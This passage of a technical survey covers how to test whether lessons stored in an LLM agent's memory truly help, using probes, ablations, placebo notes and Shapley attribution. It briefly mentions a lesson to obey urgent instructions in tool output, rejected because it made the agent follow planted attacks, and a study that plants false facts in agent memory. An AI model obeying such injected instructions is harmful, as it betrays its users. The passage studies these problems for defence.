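- Target probes ($T$, 8 by default) meet the condition but differ from the source episode. The lesson should help.
- Falsification probes ($F$, 16) try to expose a lesson that is too broad. They include tasks near the edge of the condition and decoys that resemble the source but need different behaviour.
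- Regression probes ($R$, 16) are tasks the agent already solves. The lesson shouldn't spoil them.

FGSE then calculates the average gain, the share of falsification probes that go wrong, and the average damage:

$$\hat G = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}\Delta_h(x), \qquad \hat D_{\text{reg}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x\in R}\max(0,-\Delta_h(x)),$$

$$\hat P_{\text{fail}} = \frac{\text{probes in } F \text{ where the score falls or the expected effect is missing}}{|F|}.$$

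By default, FGSE stores the lesson only if $\hat G \ge 0.03$, $\hat P_{\text{fail}} \le 0.05$ and $\hat D_{\text{reg}} \le 0.01$. If the lesson helps but fails in cases that a narrower condition would exclude, it rewrites the condition once and tests the lesson again. Otherwise it rejects the lesson.

One lesson told the agent to edit the existing calendar event whenever a request mentioned "reschedule". It raised target scores by 10.4 points but failed 3 of 16 falsification probes, such as requests to create a second event. FGSE narrowed the lesson to requests to change the time of the only matching event. The narrower version raised scores by 7.6 points and caused no falsification failures, and FGSE stored it. Another lesson told the agent to obey urgent instructions in a tool's output. It sped up some tasks, but FGSE rejected it because it also made the agent obey planted attacks.

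From one set of 380 candidate lessons, FGSE stored 104. It rejected 101 others that a test of average gain alone would have accepted. Those 101 went wrong on 22.8% of falsification probes, compared with 1.3% for the stored lessons.

With DeepSeek-V3.1, FGSE solved 39.8% of WebArena tasks. ACE, a memory method that keeps revising a written playbook, solved 26.4% with the same model. The next table shows the results of removing or replacing one part of FGSE at a time. A harmful lesson is a stored lesson that lowered scores on tasks held back for evaluation.

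| Version of FGSE | WebArena tasks solved | Stored lessons that were harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 39.8% | 3.6% |
| Free-form lessons instead of four parts | 35.6% | 11.3% |
| No target probes | 36.8% | 8.2% |
| No falsification probes | 37.4% | 10.6% |
| No regression probes | 38.2% | 8.1% |
| No narrowing of conditions | 37.1% | 4.4% |
| A language model's judgement instead of automatic checks | 36.7% | 9.4% |

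Every part seems to help, and writing the lesson as a claim helps most. The last row is a concern for office work, where automatic checks are rare. FGSE excludes any probe it can't check reliably, so it is little use for tasks like writing a tactful email. Its results also depend on whether the probes resemble the tasks the agent later faces.

By default, a lesson gets only 16 falsification probes. A single failure would put it over the 5% limit, so it has to pass all of them. A lesson that goes wrong in 10% of such cases still has a 19% chance of passing all 16. It would take 59 probes without a failure to be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 5%. Tang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a stricter rule that allows for this uncertainty, but their main rule uses the observed averages.

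A lesson that has no effect can also easily pass the test of average gain by luck. Suppose the agent solves half of the target tasks with or without the lesson, and each of the eight probes runs once each way. The agent then has a 40% chance of solving at least one more task with the lesson than without it, a gain of 12.5 points or more. Repeating each probe reduces this problem but takes more runs, and running all 40 probes with and without one lesson already takes 80.

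FGSE should still reject most purely superstitious lessons, because it requires a lesson to help as well as do no harm. But it would miss an unnecessary step inside a useful lesson. For example, "Clear the cache, then export as PDF for this client" would improve the target tasks and do no damage, so FGSE would store the whole lesson, including the unnecessary cache step. This is the main reason to test individual steps first.

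### The tests applied to the report episode

Each lesson from the report episode has a different weak point, so a different test decides its fate.

| Lesson | Deciding test | Likely result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in before looking for the report | Remove the login from the repaired episode | Success falls from 70% to zero | Store |
| Clear the cache before exporting | Keep, remove and replace | About 70% in every arm | Leave out |
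| Send reports as PDF | Try it with the accountant who needs a spreadsheet | The task fails | Store with "for this client" |
| The dashboard cannot produce PDFs | Open the export menu | PDF is on the list | Reject |
| Open the attachment before sending it | Plant a damaged file | The agent notices the damage | Store if the extra action is cheap |

A few runs without the login are enough to test whether the task needs it. If the task still succeeded 70% of the time without it, five failures in a row would have a probability of about 0.2%.

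Clearing the cache is harder to test. Suppose 25 of 36 runs succeed with the step and 26 of 36 without it. The 95% interval for the difference still includes a benefit of up to 18 percentage points from clearing the cache. Showing that removing the step lowers the success rate by less than 10 points would take about 260 runs per arm, even if the true difference is zero. But the system can leave a step out of a lesson without proving it useless. It makes more sense to require evidence that the step helps, except where skipping it could cause serious damage and taking it has almost no downside.

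### When the agent can't replay the task

A system can sometimes make a risky replay safe by stopping it early. For example, a test of whether clearing the cache helps the export can end once the file is ready, before the agent emails anyone. To test the email itself, the agent can send it to a test inbox.

Other tasks, such as a payment through a live bank account, can't be replayed safely or affordably. The system can then store the lesson as a guess, along with its source: "Clearing the cache may help exports. This is based on one complete export on 3 March. The agent has never tried exporting without clearing it." It can also store only the observation: "On 3 March the agent cleared the cache, then exported a complete CSV file." A guess is acceptable when following it takes little effort and can be undone. If following it could do damage, the observation is safer because it doesn't recommend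 an action, although a model might still treat it as advice.

*Holding a Steady Course* (Fan, Steenhoek and colleagues, 2026) describes KEEL, a memory system that tracks how well supported each claim is. If a task only partly succeeded, a claim from it about how to carry out a computation starts as a draft, which the agent doesn't see. Support from another task makes the claim provisional and visible, and further successful use makes it confirmed. If there is evidence against a claim, KEEL marks it as contradicted, and a corrected version replaces it. KEEL hides contradicted and retired claims from the agent but keeps them on record.

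KEEL raised the share of tasks solved from 44.0% to 65.7% with Claude Opus 4.6, but lowered it from 37.3% to 28.9% with the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the status of each claim contributed.

KEEL's process for confirming lessons would not screen out a superstitious step if the agent never skips that step. A guess about an untested step should become a confirmed lesson only if comparisons with runs that omit the step support it.

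KEEL's rules for failures are more cautious. A diagnostic lesson records what went wrong, what to inspect and how to verify it. A corrective lesson also records what to do instead, and it requires direct evidence of the cause. If the report episode ends with only the label "failure", the system should store no more than "The task failed after the agent sent a CSV; check which format the client needs." If the client replies "we needed a PDF", the system has direct evidence and can store "Send this client's reports as PDF" without a replay.

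## Tests of a memory already in use

An agent may already have stored hundreds of untested lessons. Old lessons are harder to check than new ones because they have influenced the runs that now seem to support them. Five audits can help: erasing a lesson, replacing it with an irrelevant note, swapping the outcome it came from, tracing the evidence for it, and occasionally skipping the step it recommends.

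### Why a success count can't test a lesson

Suppose the cache lesson has been in the agent's prompt for 100 runs. The agent cleared the cache every time, and 80 exports succeeded. 80 would still have succeeded without that step, so the step's $\Delta$ is zero.

The record can't show whether the step helps, because every recorded run includes it. The success rate could be the same if the step were a login that every export needs, if it had no effect, or if it were harmful and 95 of the 100 runs would have succeeded without it. After 10,000 such runs, the 95% interval around the 80% success rate would shrink from about eight points either way to less than one, but all three explanations would still fit.

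Some systems judge a memory by whether the runs that retrieved it succeeded. Simsek (2026), in *When to Forget*, proposes two counters for each memory, one for successful runs that retrieved it and one for failed runs that did. In one example, a memory with 80 successes and 20 failures gets the status "High evidence; reliable". Simsek acknowledges that the counters measure association, not causation.

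Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoMeRL*, work out how large the error can be. If $\hat Q$ is the success rate over $n$ runs with a memory and $\theta$ is the memory's real contribution, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}[(\hat Q - \theta)^2] = (v^0 + a)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Here $v^0$ is the success rate without the memory, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the outcomes, and $a$ is any bias from how the system chooses memories, such as retrieving this one mainly for easy tasks. For the cache lesson, with $a = 0$, the error after 100 runs is $0.64 + 0.0016$, and more runs shrink only the second term.

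Success counts can still show that a lesson has stopped working. In one of Simsek's simulations, a memory about Czechoslovakia went out of date and its success rate fell from about 97% to 17%. Simsek also found that the counts remained usable when the agent retrieved memories with good records more often. But that simulated agent drew only eight of 100 memories per run, so each memory was often absent. When a useful memory and a nearly useless one always appeared together, both scored about 0.49.

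Retrieving the same number of lessons in every run also makes it impossible to tell from the log how much any single lesson helps. Suppose each run retrieves three lessons and 80% of runs succeed. The lessons could be worthless, with the same success rate without them, or each could add ten percentage points to a base rate of 50%. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (Behnam, 2026) proves that the problem remains however long the log is. In the 55 benchmark configurations that Behnam checked, the log didn't determine the value of any lesson. A log may still show that one lesson is worth more than another, but not whether either improves on having no lesson.

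### Erase the lesson and rerun

To test a lesson directly, a developer can copy the memory, delete the lesson from the copy, and run the same tasks with both versions. The developer then compares how often the agent succeeds and how often it takes the recommended step. If the lesson is to clear the cache, and the agent without it stops clearing the cache but succeeds just as often, the lesson is probably superstitious. The developer has to delete every mention of the lesson, as *Is this machine playing?* did, because a reworded mention could keep the behaviour going.

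The main false alarm occurs when erasing a useful lesson doesn't change what the agent does. If the agent usually takes the step even without the lesson, the comparison shows only a small part of the step's effect. The agent may also never have seen the lesson. In *Causal Memory Policy*, Behnam and Wang (2026) found that retrieval never returned 54% of the memories needed to answer questions on one benchmark and 67% on another. Erasing any of these would have changed nothing, even though the agent needed them. *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which nothing ever read the stored records, so both sides of every earlier comparison had run without memory.

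A useless lesson can also appear to matter, because any change to a prompt can change the answer. In *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had a model answer factual questions with and without one memory, keeping the other text the same. Adding memories paired with random questions corrected 11.8% of the wrong answers and spoiled 14.5% of the right ones. Some of these memories contained relevant information, so the effect of adding arbitrary text is probably smaller. But in 10% of cases, just moving a memory to another position changed whether it counted as helpful, harmful or neutral.

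Results also vary between identical runs, as the reruns without memory in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* showed. One changed result is weak evidence, so the audit needs repeated runs on matching tasks. The two versions must also differ only in the lesson. *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference* reports an apparent 37-point benefit from memory that shrank to one point after the researchers made the same correction to how they read answers from runs with and without memory.

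### Replace the lesson with an irrelevant note

Erasing a lesson also shortens the prompt and removes a reminder that the agent has experience. To separate these effects from the effect of the advice, a third version of the memory replaces the lesson with a true but irrelevant note, such as "The dashboard's logo is blue," with the same length, format and position.

Suppose the agent succeeds in 80% of runs with the cache lesson, 80% with the irrelevant note about the logo, and 70% with neither. The audit compares the lesson with the note and finds no difference, so the lesson's advice probably has no effect. Erasing the lesson without testing the note would show only the drop from 80% to 70%, which would suggest that the lesson helps.

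*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) reports the results of this test for a useful memory. The researchers stopped runs when the agent's working context was cleared, then continued each run with the agent's own notes, blank notes, or notes of the same length from a different task. Blank notes lowered the success rate by 14.1 percentage points and the mismatched notes by 11.5. Most of the benefit therefore depended on having the right content, although notes from another task can also mislead an agent, so they are a harsher comparison than a note about a logo.

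This audit gives a false alarm if the replacement isn't neutral. A note that the dashboard was recently redesigned could make the agent more careful, so that a useful lesson looks no better than an irrelevant one. In *VibeMemBench* (2026), a passage about dumplings and a sleeping cat changed the success rates of three coding models by only 0.7 to 3.4 points, which could be chance. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) used a memory about a houseplant in a study of which news outlets models cite. The memory had no detectable overall effect across six models, but one model included right-leaning outlets 20 points more often. The study made many comparisons, so that result could also be chance. Using several irrelevant notes makes the audit less dependent on any one that happens to matter.

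### Swap the outcome and write the lesson again

This audit tests whether a lesson depends on luck. The developer takes the run that the lesson came from, changes only its ending from success to failure or the reverse, and has the same model write new lessons from both versions. Other sessions of the model then attempt the task, each with one of these lessons. The audit measures how much more often they take the step the original lesson is about after reading a lesson from the successful version than after reading one from the failed version.

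A large difference between the lessons written from two versions of a run is suspicious if the changed ending contains no information about the cause. For example, the model might write "clear the cache before exporting" when the export completes and "don't clear the cache before exporting" when the run ends in a temporary server error. Nakayashiki compared one lesson from each version of a run in this way. To audit a single lesson, the model should write several from each version, because the wording and advice can vary by chance.

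The main cause of false alarms is a new ending that should change the lesson. If the client now replies "we needed a PDF", for example, the model should give different advice. Even an unexplained failure is some evidence when the agent has no other record of a method's reliability, so a modest change can be reasonable.

The audit can also miss a superstition, because a model that already tends to recommend clearing caches may do so after both endings. A lesson that began with a lucky outcome can still be true, so a bad audit result is a reason to test the procedure before deciding whether to delete it.

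### Trace where the support came from

A developer can sometimes tell from the logs alone that nobody has tested a lesson. For each run that counts in the lesson's favour, the developer checks whether the lesson was in the prompt and whether the agent took the step it recommends. The developer then counts the supporting runs that took place without the lesson, and looks for any runs in which the agent did not take the step.

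All 80 later successes credited to the cache lesson come from runs in which the agent followed it. The only independent support for the lesson is the original export, and no run shows what happens when the cache isn't cleared. This pattern is the warning sign for a superstition. WikiTrace, the memory system in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, already links each lesson to its source run, but this audit also needs links from the lesson to the later runs that used it.

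*Belief Memory* (2026) describes a "self-reinforcing error", which occurs when an agent acts on a stored conclusion and produces observations that seem to support it. The paper's system gives each conclusion a probability and combines evidence with a rule called noisy-OR. In the rule's basic form, $n$ pieces of evidence of strength $p$ combine to $1-(1-p)^n$, so five pieces of strength 0.3 give 83%. This calculation assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, but five runs that followed the same lesson don't provide independent evidence.

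Tracing can raise false alarms because necessary steps leave the same record as unnecessary ones. For example, an agent that always logs in before exporting has no record of a successful export without a login, even though the login is necessary. Tracing can therefore show that a lesson is untested, but not that it is useless.

### Leave the step out now and then

To test whether a remembered step helps, an agent can skip it in a random share of its ordinary runs and compare the results. The system should decide before each run whether the agent will skip the step, record that decision, and check whether the agent followed it. The check is needed because an agent may clear the cache out of habit even when the lesson telling it to do so is hidden. The test should exclude steps whose omission could cause lasting damage, such as checking the recipient of a confidential report.

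The audit measures $\Delta$, and an estimate near zero with a narrow interval indicates an idle step. If the agent skips the cache step in 100 of 1,000 runs and succeeds 80% of the time either way, the 95% interval extends about eight points on each side of the estimate. Skipping the step in half the runs would narrow this to five points. Skipping it less often causes fewer failures if the step matters. With a $\Delta$ of 30 points, skipping it in a tenth of runs lowers the overall success rate by three points.

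Behnam and Wang apply a similar idea to retrieval by reserving places in the prompt for randomly chosen memories. They spread the turns evenly, so with two places, 90 runs and 32 memories, each memory gets five or six. Independent random draws would leave about a third of the memories with fewer than five. Their estimates ranked a needed memory above an unneeded one 66% of the time, a real but modest improvement on the 54% they got when they randomised what was in the store but left retrieval alone. Guessing would score 50%.

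Behnam's system, LEDGER, varies the number of memories it retrieves and includes relevant ones the agent has seldom seen. On one benchmark, this raised the share of memories whose value could be determined from the log from 0.1% to 79.7%. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points on that benchmark but rose by 2.7 points on another, where ordinary retrieval had missed most of the evidence.

Effects that carry over between runs can make a useful step look unnecessary. Suppose a full cache does spoil exports but takes a week to fill. If the agent skips clearing the cache for one day, exports will still work and the step will appear to do nothing. In such cases, the agent should skip the step for several weeks at a time, choosing the periods at random.

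### When lessons hide each other's effects

Removing one lesson at a time fails if another lesson has the same effect. Suppose that on a different dashboard, clearing the cache sometimes logs the agent out, and the memory holds two versions of the advice, "clear the cache before exporting" and "start every export with an empty cache". If either is removed, the agent may still clear the cache because of the other.

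| Lessons left in memory | Exports that succeed |
|---|---|
| Both | 80% |
| Only the first | 80% |
| Only the second | 80% |
| Neither | 95% |

Each lesson looks harmless when the developer erases it alone, because the other still makes the agent clear the cache. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove in *MeClear* that this happens whenever either of two memories is enough to cause the same harm. They propose using the Shapley value, which also divides credit between steps that can replace each other. In either order, adding the first lesson lowers success by 15 points and adding the second changes nothing, so each lesson gets the average, −7.5 points.

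*MeClear* tested this by planting false facts in the memories of an agent that answered questions about long conversations. When two planted facts caused the same error, removing memories one at a time restored the right answer in 6.3% of cases, compared with 68.4% for the Shapley method. With a single planted fact, the two methods performed about equally well (87.2% and 89.6%). One-at-a-time removal is therefore a reasonable start if the lessons don't overlap.

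The agent in those tests retrieved only five memories at once, which allows just 32 combinations. Testing every combination is impractical for a large store. *MemTrial* (2026), a study of agents that manage investments, uses a fractional factorial design, which tests four factors in eight combinations instead of all sixteen. If the factors were lessons, each would be present in four combinations and absent from four, so 100 runs of each combination would give 400 runs with the lesson and 400 without it. In the example above, the two cache lessons would again get −7.5 points each. The results can be misleading if three lessons together have an effect that no smaller group has.

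A simpler method is to group lessons by the action they recommend and erase each group together. If success doesn't change, the action probably has no effect. If success changes, the developer can restore the lessons one by one.

Overlap can also hide benefits. If two lessons both tell the agent to send a PDF, each looks unnecessary while the other is present. A developer should therefore rerun the test after every deletion. When the system always retrieves two lessons together, a developer can't use the log to separate their effects, so Behnam treats them as one unit.

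Some methods estimate the value of individual memories without observing outcomes. *MemLens* (2026) also uses Shapley values, but a language model scores how useful each set of memories is. The model could give the lesson about clearing the cache a high score because it sounds sensible, even if it never helped an export.

### How independent is the evidence in *Memory as Belief*?

*Memory as Belief* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents BEAM, which combines erasure with a measure of uncertainty. BEAM treats the probability that a lesson helps on a task as unknown and describes it with a Beta distribution. If all probabilities are equally likely at the start, a lesson with one success in one try gets an average estimate of 67%, while a lesson with 97 successes in 100 tries gets 96%. Ranking by plain success rate would put the first lesson ahead, at 100% to 97%.

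BEAM uses a small language model to predict the distribution from the task and the lesson, rather than keeping such counts for each lesson. The same lesson can therefore be valuable for one task and worthless for another. The system then works in three steps.

1. Choose: BEAM draws a random value from each candidate's distribution, combines it with the similarity of the texts, and gives the agent up to three lessons. An uncertain lesson sometimes draws a high value, which gives it a chance to prove itself.
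2. Rerun: after the task, the agent tries it again without each lesson in turn.
3. Update: BEAM trains the small model to predict a target score based on those results.

The target for lesson $i$ is

$$y_i = \lambda\,\frac{1 + A_i}{2} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{R + \bar R_i}{2}.$$

Here $R$ is 1 if the agent succeeded with all the lessons and 0 if it failed. $A_i$ is $R$ minus the result without lesson $i$, and $\bar R_i$ is the average result of the reruns that kept lesson $i$ and left out a different one. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two parts.

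The part with $A_i$ is real evidence about the lesson because it includes a run without the lesson. The other part credits the lesson just for being present when the agent succeeds. If the agent solves a task both with and without the cache lesson, $A_i$ is 0 and both $R$ and $\bar R_i$ are 1, so the target is $1-\lambda/2$. This is above the neutral value of one half unless $\lambda$ is 1. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time regardless of the lesson, the average target is $0.8 - 0.3\lambda$, or 0.65 when the two parts have equal weight.

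BEAM's evidence for a lesson therefore still depends partly on the lesson being present. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 would remove the credit for being present. BEAM's training also ranks lessons for the same task by $A_i$ alone, which should put a useful lesson above an idle one. But an idle lesson can still enter the prompt if there are too few better candidates, because BEAM doesn't require a lesson to do better than leaving its place empty.

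Removing one lesson at a time can also mislead BEAM when a duplicate of that lesson remains and hides the effect of removing it. The agent also receives a summary of the chosen lessons, so a fair rerun has to rewrite that summary without the lesson under test. BEAM writes new lessons from runs that had old ones in the prompt, so an idle step could reappear in a new lesson even after the old one has lost credit.

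With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, BEAM averaged 53.4% on five benchmarks of reasoning and programming, compared with 49.5% for the best of the other memory systems and 48.2% without memory. When Xu and colleagues replaced the reruns with a test of each lesson on its own, scores fell on all three benchmarks where they tried it. This supports testing each lesson together with the others the agent will see. But the tasks were questions and coding problems with checkable answers, so the results don't show whether BEAM would remove an unnecessary step from an office procedure.

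### Choosing a remedy

Once an agent deletes a memory, it may not be able to test it again. Behnam and Wang therefore delete a memory only if its estimated effect is clearly negative. If the memory could affect ten times as many queries as the agent will handle before the next review, their rule requires an estimate about 0.9 standard errors below zero. In their tests, the rule lowered the number of needed memories lost per 100 deletions from 9.0 to 5.2.

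The same rule would usually keep the cache lesson, because the lesson's effect is zero and the rule doesn't penalize keeping a useless memory. But an unnecessary step in a procedure wastes the agent's time, so it makes sense to delete the step once the interval around zero is narrow enough to rule out a worthwhile benefit.

Removing a failed lesson from the agent's prompts but keeping an archived copy is safer than deleting it. Behnam and Wang found that a memory's measured value on some questions barely predicted its value on others, so a lesson that fails on today's tasks may be useful later. The system should also save the test result, for example "Clearing the cache made no difference in 1,000 exports." Otherwise a model that rereads the old runs may write the same lesson again.

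Tracing costs the least, so a developer can start there and save the reruns for lessons that look doubtful.

| Failure | Audit | Cost | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All later support comes from runs that followed the lesson | Trace the support | A search of the logs | Mark as uncertain, then retest by leaving the step out |
| The advice changes with a chance outcome | Swap the outcome | Several model calls | Mark as uncertain and retest |
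| The lesson contains an idle step | Leave the step out at random | Some failures if the step proves useful | Delete the step |
| An irrelevant note helps just as much | Replace the lesson | Three sets of runs | Delete the lesson |
| The lesson helps on some tasks and harms others | Erase it and compare results by type of task | Two sets of runs for each type | Narrow the condition |
| Several lessons cause the same harm | Erase them as a group | Eight combinations for four lessons, with repeated runs | Delete the harmful lessons and retest the rest |
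| The lesson never reaches the prompt | Check the logs, then reserve a place for it | One place in the prompt | Retest before deciding |
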